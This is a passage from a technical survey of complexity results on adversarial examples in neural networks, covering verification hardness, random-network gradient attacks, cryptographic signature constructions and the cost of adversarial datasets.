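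Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that one can't do much better than this enumeration. They assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It states that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, meaning in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Under this hypothesis, for any fixed number of layers from two upwards, no algorithm can decide whether a network's output is positive anywhere in time

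$$\rho(d)\cdot N^{o(d)},$$

where $N$ is the length of the network's description in bits and $\rho$ can be any function. A running time of $2^d N^3$ would have made ten inputs manageable, at about a thousand times $N^3$, and the theorem rules it out. It also rules out $N^{\sqrt d}$. The exponent of $N$ has to grow in proportion to $d$, as it does in the enumeration, though a better algorithm could still reduce it by a constant factor.

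This is difficult to prove because the proof must encode a hard problem in very few inputs. Froese and colleagues use a graph in which each node has one of $k$ colours, and ask whether it contains $k$ nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. Their network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a node. For example, a graph with three colours and two nodes of each colour could have red nodes numbered 1 and 2, green nodes numbered 4 and 8, and blue nodes numbered 13 and 21. These numbers are chosen so that every pair has a different sum, which means the sum of the red and green inputs identifies the two selected nodes. A sum of 6 can only come from red 2 and green 4.

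The network adds up two kinds of narrow spikes of height 1. One kind occurs where an input is close to a node's number, and the other where the sum of two inputs is close to the sum of two connected nodes' numbers. At $(2, 4, 13)$ the output is 3 for the nodes plus 1 for each connection among them, so it reaches 6 only if every pair is connected. If the graph has no such triple, the output never exceeds 5. For a graph with 100 nodes in each of ten colours, the network has only ten inputs, but they can select $10^{20}$ combinations of nodes.

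### Narrow networks

Froese and colleagues also prove that with a single input the problem becomes NP-hard again if the network can be arbitrarily deep. This raises the question of whether limiting the width, the number of units in each hidden layer, would make the problem easier. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study whether an ordinary feedforward network that takes one number $x$ between 0 and 1 gives a prescribed output for some $x$.

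At width 1 the answer is easy to compute. Each layer passes on a single number, so the network's output only rises or only falls as $x$ increases, and it has few linear pieces. The problem is NP-complete at width 4, and its complexity at widths 2 and 3 is open.

The proof of this result has to encode a whole truth assignment in one number $x$. It writes $x$ in base 4, using only the digits 1 for true and 3 for false. Numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so a continuous function can output 1 on the first interval, 3 on the second, and rise in the gap between them. Binary digits don't work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = \tfrac12$, and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions. Multiplying $x$ by 4 and subtracting the first digit moves the next digit to the front. For example, $x = 7/16$ has the digits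 1 and 3, which means "true, false". The network extracts the 1 and computes $4 \cdot \tfrac{7}{16} - 1 = \tfrac34$, whose only digit is 3.

To evaluate a clause, the network sets a second number, the flag, to 3/4, then reads through the digits and clears the flag the first time a digit makes one of the clause's literals true. In the paper's example, the formula is $(y_1 \vee \neg y_2) \wedge (\neg y_1 \vee y_2)$. At $x = 7/16$, the network clears the flag for the first clause but not the second, so it outputs 3/4. At $x = 5/16$, which means "true, true", it clears both flags and outputs 0. Three units per layer are enough for this, so the problem is NP-complete at width 3 if $x$ must be a valid code. With that restriction, only width 2 remains open.

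A searcher can also try values of $x$ that are not valid codes. The 2017 proof had a similar gap because it did not rule out $x = \tfrac12$. To rule out invalid values, the paper builds a small network of width 2 that, applied $n$ times, outputs zero only when $x$ is very close to one of the $2^n$ valid codes. A fourth unit in each layer carries the error from this check to the output.

The result depends on inputs with very many digits. Two codes for 100 variables can differ by as little as $10^{-60}$, which is generally far too small for 64-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1 to resolve. If the single input is an 8-bit pixel, a searcher can try all 256 values. The network is also extremely deep because it processes each variable once per clause, which takes 40,000 steps for 100 variables and 400 clauses. The theorem excludes a general exact method whose running time stays polynomial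 just because the layers are narrow.

*Iterated Narrow Networks*, by Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), studies a different kind of object, a single block of width 4 applied repeatedly to its own output, as happens when a neural controller steers a machine step by step. The question is whether some starting point in a given box leads to a given target region within $T$ steps. If the input writes $T$ as a row of $T$ marks, the question is NP-complete. If the input gives $T$ in binary, where a million takes only 20 digits, the question is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, which means no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

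The problem is undecidable because the repeated block can simulate any computer program. This result does not apply to an attack on an ordinary classifier, which involves a single pass through a fixed number of layers. The paper also shows that verification is NP-complete for ordinary networks of width 4 with four inputs that range over a box.

### Noise on the weights

All these constructions use carefully chosen weights, so the hardness may depend on exact coincidences that a little random noise would destroy. In linear programming, the simplex method is very slow on some contrived problems but provably fast on average once random noise is added to their coefficients. This result comes from smoothed analysis, which lets an adversary choose the problem and then averages the running time over small random changes to its numbers.

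Soltanalian, in the technical report that also supplied the four-ReLU-per-clause network, shows that adding noise to a network's weights and biases does not make exact verification easy in general. In his theorem, the original weights and biases lie between $-1$ and 1. Each receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, and is then rounded to a fine grid. Suppose that, for every original network, an exact verifier had an expected running time polynomial in the size of the network, the number of bits and the inverse of the noise level. Then a randomised algorithm could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which complexity theorists write as NP ⊆ BPP and consider very unlikely.

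Each satisfied clause adds 1/3 to that network's output, so a threshold between formulas with and without a solution has a margin of only 1/6 on each side, however many clauses $m$ there are. The network has up to 14 coefficients per clause, so the total effect of the noise can grow in proportion to $m$. Soltanalian bounds this effect by a weighted sum of the individual changes, whose expected value is at most about $0.009m$. From 19 clauses on, $0.009m$ exceeds 1/6, and the bound no longer guarantees that the answer stays the same.

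He therefore starts from formulas with a much larger gap. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard even to tell formulas that have a solution from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than nine tenths of the clauses. The largest output is then $m/3 = 20m/60$ for formulas with a solution and at most $18m/60$ for the others. A threshold at $19m/60$ leaves a margin of $m/60$, or about $0.017m$, on each side.

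Now the margin and the expected effect of the noise both grow in proportion to $m$, and the margin is always nearly twice as large. Random deviations from the expected effect partly cancel and grow only like $\sqrt m$, so noise is less likely to change the correct answer for longer formulas. The probability is at most $e^{-m/8}$, which is 0.03% for 64 clauses.

To solve such a formula, one could build its network, add the noise and run the supposed fast verifier with a time limit. With high probability, the verifier's answer would be correct for the original formula.

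The theorem counters the explanation that hard networks are hard only because their weights line up exactly. It concerns noise around a network that an adversary has designed, and Soltanalian says explicitly that it does not show that typical trained networks are hard. It also leaves open whether stronger noise would make the search easier.

### Cases that are easy

The most useful easy case is a network in which few ReLUs can switch inside the perturbation ball, because an exact search can then try every activation pattern. If a quick calculation of upper and lower bounds shows that all but 12 of 10,000 units stay on or stay off throughout the ball, solving 4,096 linear programs per rival label, one for each on/off pattern of those 12 units, determines whether an adversarial example exists. If the network has no ReLUs, one linear program per rival label is enough, and *Robustness Verification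 in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) accordingly places the problem in P for the L1 and max norms.

Another easy case that Marro and Lombardi cite is the degree-2 polynomial threshold classifier, which labels each input by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. They report that Awasthi and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm in 2019 that either proves such a classifier robust or finds an adversarial example. However, the answer can be exact for Euclidean balls, where a quadratic can be maximised in polynomial time, but not for the max norm at one fixed radius unless P = NP.

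To see why, suppose each node $i$ of a graph has an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and the function to maximize is the sum of $(x_i - x_j)^2$ over all edges. The maximum is reached when every input is 0 or 1, and the sum then counts the edges between nodes at 0 and nodes at 1. Finding the largest possible count is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for the max norm therefore needs a gap between the radius it certifies and the radius at which it finds examples.

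The search is easy for additive models if each input feature can take only a fixed number of values. An additive model passes each feature through its own function and adds up the results. *Additive Models Explained*, by Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), considers an attacker who wants to change as few features as possible, by any amount. The attacker can try each feature's values separately, note how far each feature can push the total towards the other label, and then change the features with the largest effect first. For 784 pixels with 256 values each, this takes about 200,000 evaluations of the per-feature functions.

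If the features are continuous and each function is a neural network, the problem becomes NP-complete. The features still don't interact, but finding the lowest output of even one network with a single input can be hard, as the narrow networks show.

### Finding weights that are robust

All the problems above take the network as given. A developer who wants a robust network has to choose its weights, and Marro and Lombardi prove that this is harder still. Their theorem takes an input $x$, a radius $\varepsilon$, a ReLU network with adjustable weights $\theta$, and a fast test $v$ that determines which weights are allowed. The question is whether

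$$\exists\,\theta:\quad v(\theta) = 1 \ \text{ and }\ \forall\, x' \in B(x, \varepsilon):\ f_\theta(x') = f_\theta(x).$$

The problem is to decide whether there are allowed weights that give every input in the ball the same label as $x$. (The printed formula has "implies" where this one has "and", but with "implies" any forbidden $\theta$ would satisfy it.) This problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even though it concerns robustness at only one input.

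The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains the problems that would be in NP if one could get an instant answer to any NP question. It includes both NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is strictly larger than either. An attacker needs only one input in the ball that gets a different label, but a developer who proposes weights has to show that every input in the ball keeps its label. Even for a single choice of $\theta$, that problem is coNP-complete. The min-max formula for adversarial training has the same nested form, since it looks for weights that minimize the maximum loss over the ball.

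The proof uses a formula with two groups of variables. The network's weights hold the first group and its inputs hold the second, and an adversarial example is an input that makes the formula true. For example, if the formula is $(a \vee b) \wedge (a \vee \neg b)$, where $a$ is a weight and $b$ an input, setting $a$ to false makes the network robust, because no input can make both $b$ and $\neg b$ true. If the formula is $(a \vee b) \wedge (\neg a \vee \neg b)$, no choice of weight makes the network robust, because the attacker can always set $b$ to the opposite of $a$. With a hundred weights and a hundred inputs, a naive search might have to check $2^{100}$ inputs for each of $2^{100}$ settings of the weights.

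If the test $v$ allowed all weights, the developer could set them all to zero, and the network would give every input the same label and be perfectly robust. The theorem doesn't require the network to be accurate, so $v$ has to rule out this solution. In practice, the requirement of accuracy rules it out.

Whoever has to commit first is at a disadvantage. Marro and Lombardi demonstrate this with a defence called Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack on every incoming input and rejects the input if it finds a different label within $\varepsilon$. If an attacker changes the label by moving $x$ to a point $x'$ within $\varepsilon$, the defence rejects $x'$, because $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of it and has a different label. The attacker has to go further and find a point whose entire $\varepsilon$-ball shares the wrong label. This is an "exists, for all" problem, and it is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard.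 But the defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between the two classes helps explain why attackers have broken so many published defences. Their examples include defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016, several adversarial-example detectors, "purifiers" that clean an input before classification, and ensembles of weak defences. They acknowledge that the theorem formally covers only the worst case, which is a serious problem for their explanation. Attacks are also hard in the worst case, yet attackers succeed within seconds. If worst-case hardness predicts so little about attacks on trained networks, it can't reliably show how hard they are to defend.

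They answer by analogy with logic, where "exists, for all" formulas are much harder for solvers in practice than plain satisfiability. The analogy makes a similar gap plausible for networks, but the evidence is only about formulas.

The list of broken defences doesn't fit the theorem well either. The theorem is about choosing weights during training, but detectors and purifiers act when the input arrives, and Counter-Attack shows that the asymmetry can be reversed for defences of that kind. Many of the attacks were only small modifications of existing ones, which suggests that the defences' inventors had tested against attacks that were too weak and had taken the failure of a heuristic search as a sign of robustness. Checking a finished network is a coNP problem, so $\Sigma_2^P$ isn't needed to explain this kind of mistake.

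Marro and Lombardi mention simpler advantages for the attacker, who can study the finished model and needs to fool it on only one input at a time. These advantages would remain even if every problem in this section were easy. They leave the average-case question of whether robust training is hard for typical networks to future work.

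## Random networks, where search is easy, and cryptographic ones, where it is not

Theorists designed every hard network so far, including the ones to which Soltanalian added noise. When all of a network's weights are drawn at random instead, a single step along the gradient usually finds an adversarial example. At the other extreme, cryptography can be used to build classifiers that have adversarial examples near almost every input, but no efficient search can find them.

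### Why one step is enough

Let a linear classifier compute $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and label $x$ by the sign of the result. Its gradient is $w$ at every input. Changing $x$ by a vector $u$ of length $\varepsilon$ changes the output by $w \cdot u$, which is largest when $u$ points along $w$ and then equals $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert$. The distance to the nearest input with the other label is therefore

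$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

This distance is short because outputs are usually small. The output is $f(x) = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $x$. Choose $d$ perpendicular axes, one of them along $x$. The squared cosines of the angles between $w$ and these axes add up to 1. If $w$ points in a random direction, they all have the same average, so $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$. A typical output then has size about $\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert / \sqrt d$, and dividing by $\lVert w \rVert$ gives a typical distance of about $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt d$.

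A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sqrt d$ is about 55.4. If we scale the values so that their typical size is 1, the image has length 55.4 and the typical distance is 1, or 1.8% of that length. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by about 0.018, which is 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit file on a scale from −1 to 1. In the max norm, where the best change moves every value by the same $\varepsilon$, the typical distance for Gaussian weights is 0.023, or 2.9 brightness steps.

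A random direction also has a cosine of about 1/55 with $w$, so a step in that direction has to be about 55 times as long as a step along $w$, which makes the noise as large as the image.

For a linear classifier, no search can find a shorter path to the decision boundary than the step along $w$. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) point out in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that this makes $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt d$ essentially the smallest distance one can hope for when the weights are random. With 3,072 inputs, only about 8% of random classifiers have their boundary closer to $x$ than a tenth of that distance.

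The argument assumes that $w$ is independent of $x$. When they are aligned, the distance to the boundary can be much larger. For example, a classifier can tell all-white images from all-black ones by adding up the pixels, with white as 1 and black as −1. Its weights are all 1, so a white image has $f(x) = d$ and its distance to the boundary is $f(x)/\lVert w \rVert = d/\sqrt d = 55.4$, which is the norm of the image itself. Training aligns weights with the data to some degree, so a trained network could in principle be much more robust than a random one.

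### Random networks are almost linear

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions. To turn this into a proof, one has to show that the gradient hardly changes over the length of the step. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use the inequality

$$\big| f(x+u) - f(x) - u \cdot \nabla f(x) \big| \;\le\; \lVert u \rVert \, \sup_{\lVert v \rVert \le \lVert u \rVert} \lVert \nabla f(x+v) - \nabla f(x) \rVert .$$

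If the right-hand side is small, the linear calculation still works, with $\nabla f(x)$ in place of $w$.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove this for the network

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x),$$

where every $a_i$ is 1 or −1 at random, the coordinates of each $w_i$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$, and $x$ has length $\sqrt d$. Each sum $w_i \cdot x$ then follows a standard normal distribution. Because the signs are random, the units largely cancel, and $f(x)^2$ averages 1/2. The squared length of the gradient also averages about 1/2, since half of the units are on and each $w_i$ has length about 1. The ratio of output to gradient is therefore about 1, as in the linear case.

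The gradient changes only when units switch. A step of length 1 from a point at distance 55.4 from the origin rotates the input by at most 0.018 radians. If the step is fixed before the weights are drawn, each unit switches with probability at most $0.018/\pi$, or about 0.6%. In a layer of 10,000 units, fewer than 60 would switch on average, and the rest would remain linear.

The gradient depends on the weights, so the proof has to control every direction at once. This takes up most of the proof and restricts the width. For ReLUs, the theorem requires the number of units to be between a constant times $d \log^2 d$ and roughly $\exp(d^{0.24})$. Within these limits, one gradient step of constant length flips the label with high probability.

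If we set the theorem's unspecified constants to 1, no width qualifies for CIFAR-10 images, because the lower limit is about 198,000 units and the upper limit is about 960. The theorem describes what happens as $d$ grows, so experiments are needed to find when the effect sets in. Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks for each combination of width and input dimension and attacked each network at 100 random points. With one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped the label every time once the width and input dimension both exceeded about 50. The attack also reached 100% success on networks with up to six hidden layers, though the deeper ones needed larger widths and dimensions.

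Their analysis also yields a direction that an attacker could compute once and reuse for an entire dataset. In a random two-layer ReLU network, a step along $\sum_i a_i w_i$ produces an adversarial example for any input, and only the sign of the step depends on the label. By the same averages as above, this step has to be about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient.

None of this makes exact search easy. A unit can switch somewhere in the ball of radius 1 if $|w_i \cdot x|$ is less than about 1, which holds for 68% of the units. At radius 0.1, 8% of the units can switch, which is still 800 in a layer of 10,000. A single step switches few units, but to prove that the ball contains no adversarial examples, an exact search has to account for every unit that some step could switch. Random networks should therefore show the same gap between heuristic and exact search that Marro and Lombardi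 measured on trained ones.

### More layers, more widths, convolutions

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these theorems, for deeper networks, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Their networks have a fixed number of ReLU layers with random Gaussian weights, and each layer is far narrower than the one before. Gradient flow, an idealised attack that follows the slope in infinitely small steps, flips the label with probability approaching 1 as $d$ grows. The path has length $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors.

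The proof requires only that the gradient's length stay above a constant $c$ during the attack, which is a weaker condition than near-linearity because the gradient may change direction. A path of length $\sqrt{\ln d}/c$ then lowers the output by at least $\sqrt{\ln d}$, which is more than a typical output. The gradient could become very short only if a large share of the active units switched off, but on such a short path only about $\ln d$ of the clearly active units in a layer can do so. A random matrix that maps many dimensions to few isn't weakened much by deleting even a large fraction of its columns, so the remaining units keep the gradient from becoming short.

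Bartlett and colleagues dropped the requirement that layers shrink. Their theorem covers any fixed depth, and the widths may rise and fall as long as the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. A single gradient step suffices, though the bound on its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. However, with $\ell$ hidden layers, the proof requires a minimum width of about $(C \ell \log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest width and $C$ a constant. For one hidden layer, $C = 1$ and $\log d_{\max} = 8$, this is about $10^{217}$ units. Theorists seldom try to make such exponents small, and the experiments succeeded at widths of about 50, so the number reflects the proof technique more than the networks.

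Depth has to stay bounded. Bartlett and colleagues also show that if the number of layers grows like a power of $d$, a random ReLU network may compute a nearly constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples because its output barely changes with its input.

The upper limits on width left open whether enormously wide networks might be safer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) finds that they are not. Its theorem has no upper limit on width and covers nearly any continuous activation function whose slope doesn't grow faster than a polynomial. It requires linearity only along the gradient, not in every direction around $x$. Montanari and Wu split the gradient into a part along $x$, with a length of order $1/\sqrt d$, and a perpendicular part, which is Gaussian noise with a length of order 1. For a random network,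 the adversarial change is therefore almost entirely noise unrelated to the picture, but it is the particular noise that the network responds to.

Image classifiers are usually convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional networks but doesn't give a way to find them. His argument is simplest when every activation function is odd, so that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Among all rotated copies of an input $x$, each copy and its opposite then get different labels, so each label covers half of the copies. In high dimensions, any set containing half of the copies comes within a short distance of almost all the rest, so almost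 every copy has a neighbour with the other label. The distribution of a random first layer is unchanged by these rotations, so $x$ is as likely to have such a neighbour as a random copy is. The later layers can be anything, provided that they are independent of the first.

Daniely and Mehalel gave a method for such networks in 2026. They prove that one gradient step finds an adversarial example with probability at least 95%, at a distance of order $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt d$ for typical inputs, where $d$ now counts all the input values. They assume a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, but they conjecture that the result also holds for the ReLU.

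They also assume that every layer, including the input, has a number of channels at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour photograph has three channels however many pixels it has. The usual image classifier starts with those three channels and then widens, so the theorem doesn't cover it even before training.

### How far the theorems reach into training

A random network's labels mean nothing, so an attacker who flips one does no harm. The weakness matters only if it survives training. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove that it does if training changes the weights very little.

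Training is "lazy" when a network is so wide that it can fit the data while each unit's weights stay close to where they started. Theorists like this regime because they can prove that training succeeds and that the network does well on new data. Wang and colleagues consider two-layer ReLU networks with $m$ units, in which each unit's weight vector ends up within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its random starting point, for some constant $C_0$. They show that a single gradient step of relative length about $1/\sqrt d$ flips the label. The result holds for all networks in this region at once, whatever the training method, so even adversarial training can't help as long as the weights stay there. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, the robust error (the share of inputs that the network gets wrong or an attacker can make it get wrong) is at least 90% with high probability.

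The region is small. The theorem requires at least $d^{2.4}$ units, or 234 million for CIFAR-10 images. At that width, with $C_0 = 1$, each weight vector starts with a length of about 55 and may move by 1/15,300, roughly a millionth of its length. The upper limit on width is again about $\exp(d^{0.24})$, which is below the minimum for images of this size if the constants are 1, so no width qualifies. Multiplying all the first-layer weights by the same positive number doesn't change any label, so the result extends to rescaled versions of these networks, which may lie far from the starting point.

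When Wang and colleagues let the weights move further from their starting values in experiments, robust accuracy rose. This suggests that the restriction on movement used in the proof also affects how robust a network is. A network that learns more from its data may become less fragile.

Other theorems on trained networks have a different restriction instead. Montanari and Wu report that Vardi and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow are non-robust, assuming that training ends with every training example classified correctly. Their result requires a training set of at most about $\sqrt d$ examples, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 images, while the actual CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000.

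The direct evidence in these papers is modest but supports the same conclusion. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer to tell even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled the images to length 28, the square root of their 784 pixels, so that the distance predicted for random weights is about 1. Gradient descent on 1,000 images found most adversarial examples at a distance of a few units. Training had moved the boundary further away than in a random network, but the distance was still much smaller than the length of the image.

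Adversarially trained networks are even further from linear. Bubeck and colleagues note that attacks with several steps still fool networks trained on one-step attacks. If these networks were almost linear at the relevant distance, the extra steps would help little.

### Adversarial examples behind a signature

The random-weight theorems show that adversarial examples are easy to find in some networks, but if standard cryptography is secure, they can be hard to find in others, and not only in contrived worst cases. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classifier with adversarial examples near typical inputs that no polynomial-time attacker can find with more than a negligible chance of success.

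The cryptographic constructions use digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to compute a short string, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature fits the message. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a reasonable time.

The construction starts with any classifier that an attacker can fool by changing a few bits. For each input $x$, the process that generates the data creates a new public key and attaches it to $x$, along with a signature on $x$. The new classifier returns the original classifier's label for $x$ if the signature is valid. Otherwise it rejects the input, which counts as a failed attack.

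An attacker who alters $x$ needs a valid signature for the altered version. He could try to replace the public key with his own and sign with the matching secret key. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues use an error-correcting code to turn the public key into a longer string, from which the classifier recovers the original key unless a sizeable fraction of the bits has changed.

Suppose 5 changed bits fool the old classifier, signatures have 256 bits, and the encoded key has 10,000 bits and can be recovered despite 1,000 errors. We allow the attacker 500 changes. He can alter $x$ and overwrite the whole signature with at most 261 changes, but 500 are too few to replace the key. An adversarial example exists because the altered $x$ has a valid signature under the original key, and anyone given the example can check it quickly. Finding that signature by trial could take $2^{256}$ attempts,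 about $10^{77}$, and an efficient way to find it would break the signature scheme.

The classifier contains no secret, so reading its weights doesn't help. The gradient doesn't help either, since it can show how to change the old classifier's label but not how to forge a signature. This hardness is stronger than worst-case hardness, because the data-generating process routinely produces hard instances.

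Garg and colleagues prove that such strong hardness is necessary. Suppose an efficient process generates a classifier's inputs, and the classifier is noticeably safer against efficient attackers than against unlimited ones. Then it is also possible to efficiently generate logical formulas that almost certainly have a solution, but one that no efficient algorithm can find. P ≠ NP alone is not known to imply that such formulas can be generated, because it concerns only the worst case.

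A second construction can't reject inputs and always gives one of two labels. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, but attackers with unlimited computing power can make the classifier wrong about half the time. However, it is a specially designed task and can't be wrapped around an existing classifier as the first construction can.

Such signatures would be of limited use for photographs. Recompressing an image changes its bits and invalidates the signature, so the classifier would reject a harmless copy. If someone puts a misleading sticker on a road sign before the camera takes and signs the picture, the signature is still valid. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect practical tasks such as image classification.

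An attacker can also exploit this kind of hardness. Cryptographers have described backdoors that a malicious trainer could plant in a network. A secret key makes it easy to find small input changes that flip the network's labels, while finding them without the key would require breaking the cryptography.

### When the developer has the hard problem

A separate, slightly older result is about how hard it is to learn a robust classifier. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) construct tasks for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples is enough to determine one, but no efficient algorithm can learn one from those examples.

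One cryptographic task uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Roughly, the classifier has to tell the generator's outputs from random strings. With a seed of 100 bits and outputs of 1,000 bits, there are at most $2^{100}$ outputs among $2^{1000}$ strings, so a random string is almost certain to be far from all of them. A classifier that recognises the outputs can therefore tolerate large perturbations. The generator has a trapdoor, a piece of secret information that lets such a classifier run quickly, but learning the classifier from examples would break the generator. A simple linear separator also does well on unperturbed data, but it is not robust.

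The result for their other task needs no cryptographic assumption, but it covers only learners that access the data through averages, each with a small error. Most known learning methods, including stochastic gradient descent, can work this way. The number of averages such a method needs to learn robustly grows exponentially with the dimension, even if the averages are extremely precise.

Bubeck and colleagues also show that, given unlimited time to compare candidate classifiers, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a shortage of data is not the obstacle.

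In these tasks, the developer's problem is hard and the attacker's is easy. A developer who settles for the linear separator gets a classifier that an attacker can defeat with one step along its weights. Marro and Lombardi's theorem on choosing robust weights also concerns the developer's problem, but in the worst case, whereas these tasks are hard on data drawn at random.

The two kinds of hardness can occur together. Garg and colleagues attach signatures to a task on which every efficient learner produces a fragile classifier. The developer then can't remove the adversarial examples, but efficient attackers can't find them.

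### What carries over to ordinary training

The random-weight theorems offer a possible explanation for why ordinarily trained networks are easy to attack, and a distance against which to measure attacks. They apply exactly only at the start of training, or after a lazy training run that barely moves the weights. But one can compute that distance, $|f(x)| / \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert$, on any trained network, with $f$ as the difference between the scores of two labels. Near-linearity explains why the attack is easy if a gradient step of about that length flips the label, but not if the gradient step fails and a longer search succeeds. The theorems also make it less surprising that hard instances are rare in practice, since a network doesn't need any special structure to be easy to attack, only many inputs and weights that are not closely aligned with them.

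If signatures are secure, the signature construction rules out a general theorem that adversarial examples are easy to find in every network that has them near typical inputs. But it gives little reason to expect hard-to-find adversarial examples in an ordinary image classifier. A signature check is an exact computation in which one wrong bit ruins the result, and training on labelled photographs seems unlikely to produce one by accident.

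It is harder to tell whether the learning result applies, because that depends on the data. People recognise photographs reliably, which suggests to Bubeck and colleagues that a robust classifier exists. But nobody has shown that photographs share the structure that makes the constructed tasks hard to learn. Developers may not have found the right algorithm yet, a possibility the paper lists alongside computational intractability.

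When attacks on a more robust network start to fail, the boundary may have moved further away, in which case the attacker needs larger changes to the input but not necessarily more computation. Or adversarial examples may remain nearby where the gradient doesn't lead, in which case finding them takes more computation. Garg and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks seem to resist the known attacks, while methods that certify robustness must rule out every adversarial example, including any that no efficient attacker could find.

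## What the theorem implies for the size and cost of a dataset

The theorem that finding adversarial examples is NP-complete doesn't imply that a large dataset of them must be expensive.

NP-completeness describes how the worst-case running time grows with the size of the network. Someone building a dataset usually has one network of a fixed size, and the theorem gives no minimum for the computing needed to fool it. The builder can also skip any photograph on which the search fails, whereas the theorem is about methods that must answer correctly for every network and every input. The theorem doesn't address the number of examples. If one example takes a second of computing, ten thousand similar ones take about ten thousand seconds.

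*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a short algorithm that attacks every image in a training set. It trains an ordinary classifier, picks a new target label for each image, and takes 100 gradient steps towards that label while staying within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. For the 50,000 training images, this comes to five million gradient computations, as many as 100 ordinary training passes over the same images. The result is as large as the original dataset and costs roughly as much computing as training a classifier. (The algorithm keeps every image without testing whether the attack succeeded, but that test would take only one more run of the network per image.)

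Adversarial examples can also be hard to find without being rare. In the signature construction of Garg and colleagues, they lie near typical inputs, but no efficient attacker can find them. Conversely, a linear classifier whose boundary barely enters the perturbation ball has very few adversarial examples there, yet an attacker can find one with a single gradient step.

Some adversarial datasets are scarce for reasons other than NP-completeness. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) notes that few datasets contain examples that people wrote against different models, and attributes this to the money and manual writing they require.

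### What the theorem does rule out

Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find an adversarial example for every network that has one, or certify that a dataset covers every failure. Suppose a developer attacks 10,000 images and finds adversarial examples near 9,400 of them. To declare the network safe around the other 600, the developer would have to prove that the ball around each image contains no adversarial example, which means solving a coNP-complete problem 600 times.

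NP-completeness also limits datasets for training a program to predict whether a network is vulnerable around a given input. Each example in such a dataset would contain a network, an input and a radius, labelled "vulnerable" or "safe". Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove that no polynomial-time generator can produce every correctly labelled instance of an NP-complete problem unless NP = coNP.

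A generator can produce vulnerable instances by drawing a network and two inputs at random and, if the network labels the inputs differently, choosing a radius around one that includes the other. The difficulty is in producing every safe instance. When a generator produces an instance labelled "safe", anyone who has the random bits it used can rerun it and get the same instance and label. Since the generator runs in polynomial time, these bits are a short certificate of safety. If it could produce every safe instance, every safe instance would have a short certificate, and NP would equal coNP.

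By the same argument, the problem restricted to instances that an efficient generator produces is in both NP and coNP. Yehuda and colleagues call this strictly easier than the original problem, assuming NP ≠ coNP. It may still be hard, because factoring large numbers, stated as a yes-or-no question, is also in both classes and has no known polynomial-time algorithm. The theorem doesn't establish how many instances a generator must miss, so a developer might never encounter the missed ones.

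### When people have to check the answer

The problem is in NP only if a machine can quickly check a proposed adversarial example, as it can for a slightly altered photograph. This doesn't work for text, because replacing one word can turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one. A person has to read the altered text and decide on the correct label.

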